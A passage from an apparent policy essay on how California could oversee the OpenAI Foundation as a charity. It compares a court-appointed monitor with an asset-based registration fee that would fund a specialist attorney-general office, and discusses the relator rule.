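A court-appointed monitor would see far more, because a judge could order OpenAI to pay for an outsider with engineers on staff and access to test logs. The judge's control would also rule out nuisance claims. Even $20 million a year would be only about 0.01% of the Foundation's assets. But a judge normally appoints a monitor only after a finding or a settlement, and the monitor checks compliance with a particular order. If California's present suit led to a monitor, that monitor would examine how OpenAI tests models and would have no reason to ask whether the Foundation's directors put the mission first.

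A specialist office with its own funding would be the best investment, because it could examine charities before anything went wrong. California's annual registration fee now depends on a charity's revenue and never exceeds $1,200. OpenAI's nonprofit would have owed $100 on its 2024 revenue of $691,271. An annual fee of 0.01% of assets on the largest charities would raise $16.7 million a year from the OpenAI Foundation alone. At $250,000 a person, that would pay for about 67 people, nearly a fifth of the roughly 355 the national survey counted.

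Legislators would have to set the fee by law and pool it with other charities' fees, or the office would come to depend on the goodwill of the charity it watches most closely. The staff would also still work for a politician elected by Californians. Combining the office with the relator rule could partly address this. When the attorney general turned down a request to sue, the office would have to publish its reasons, and a judge could overrule a refusal based on jobs or tax revenue rather than the interests of the charity's stated beneficiaries.
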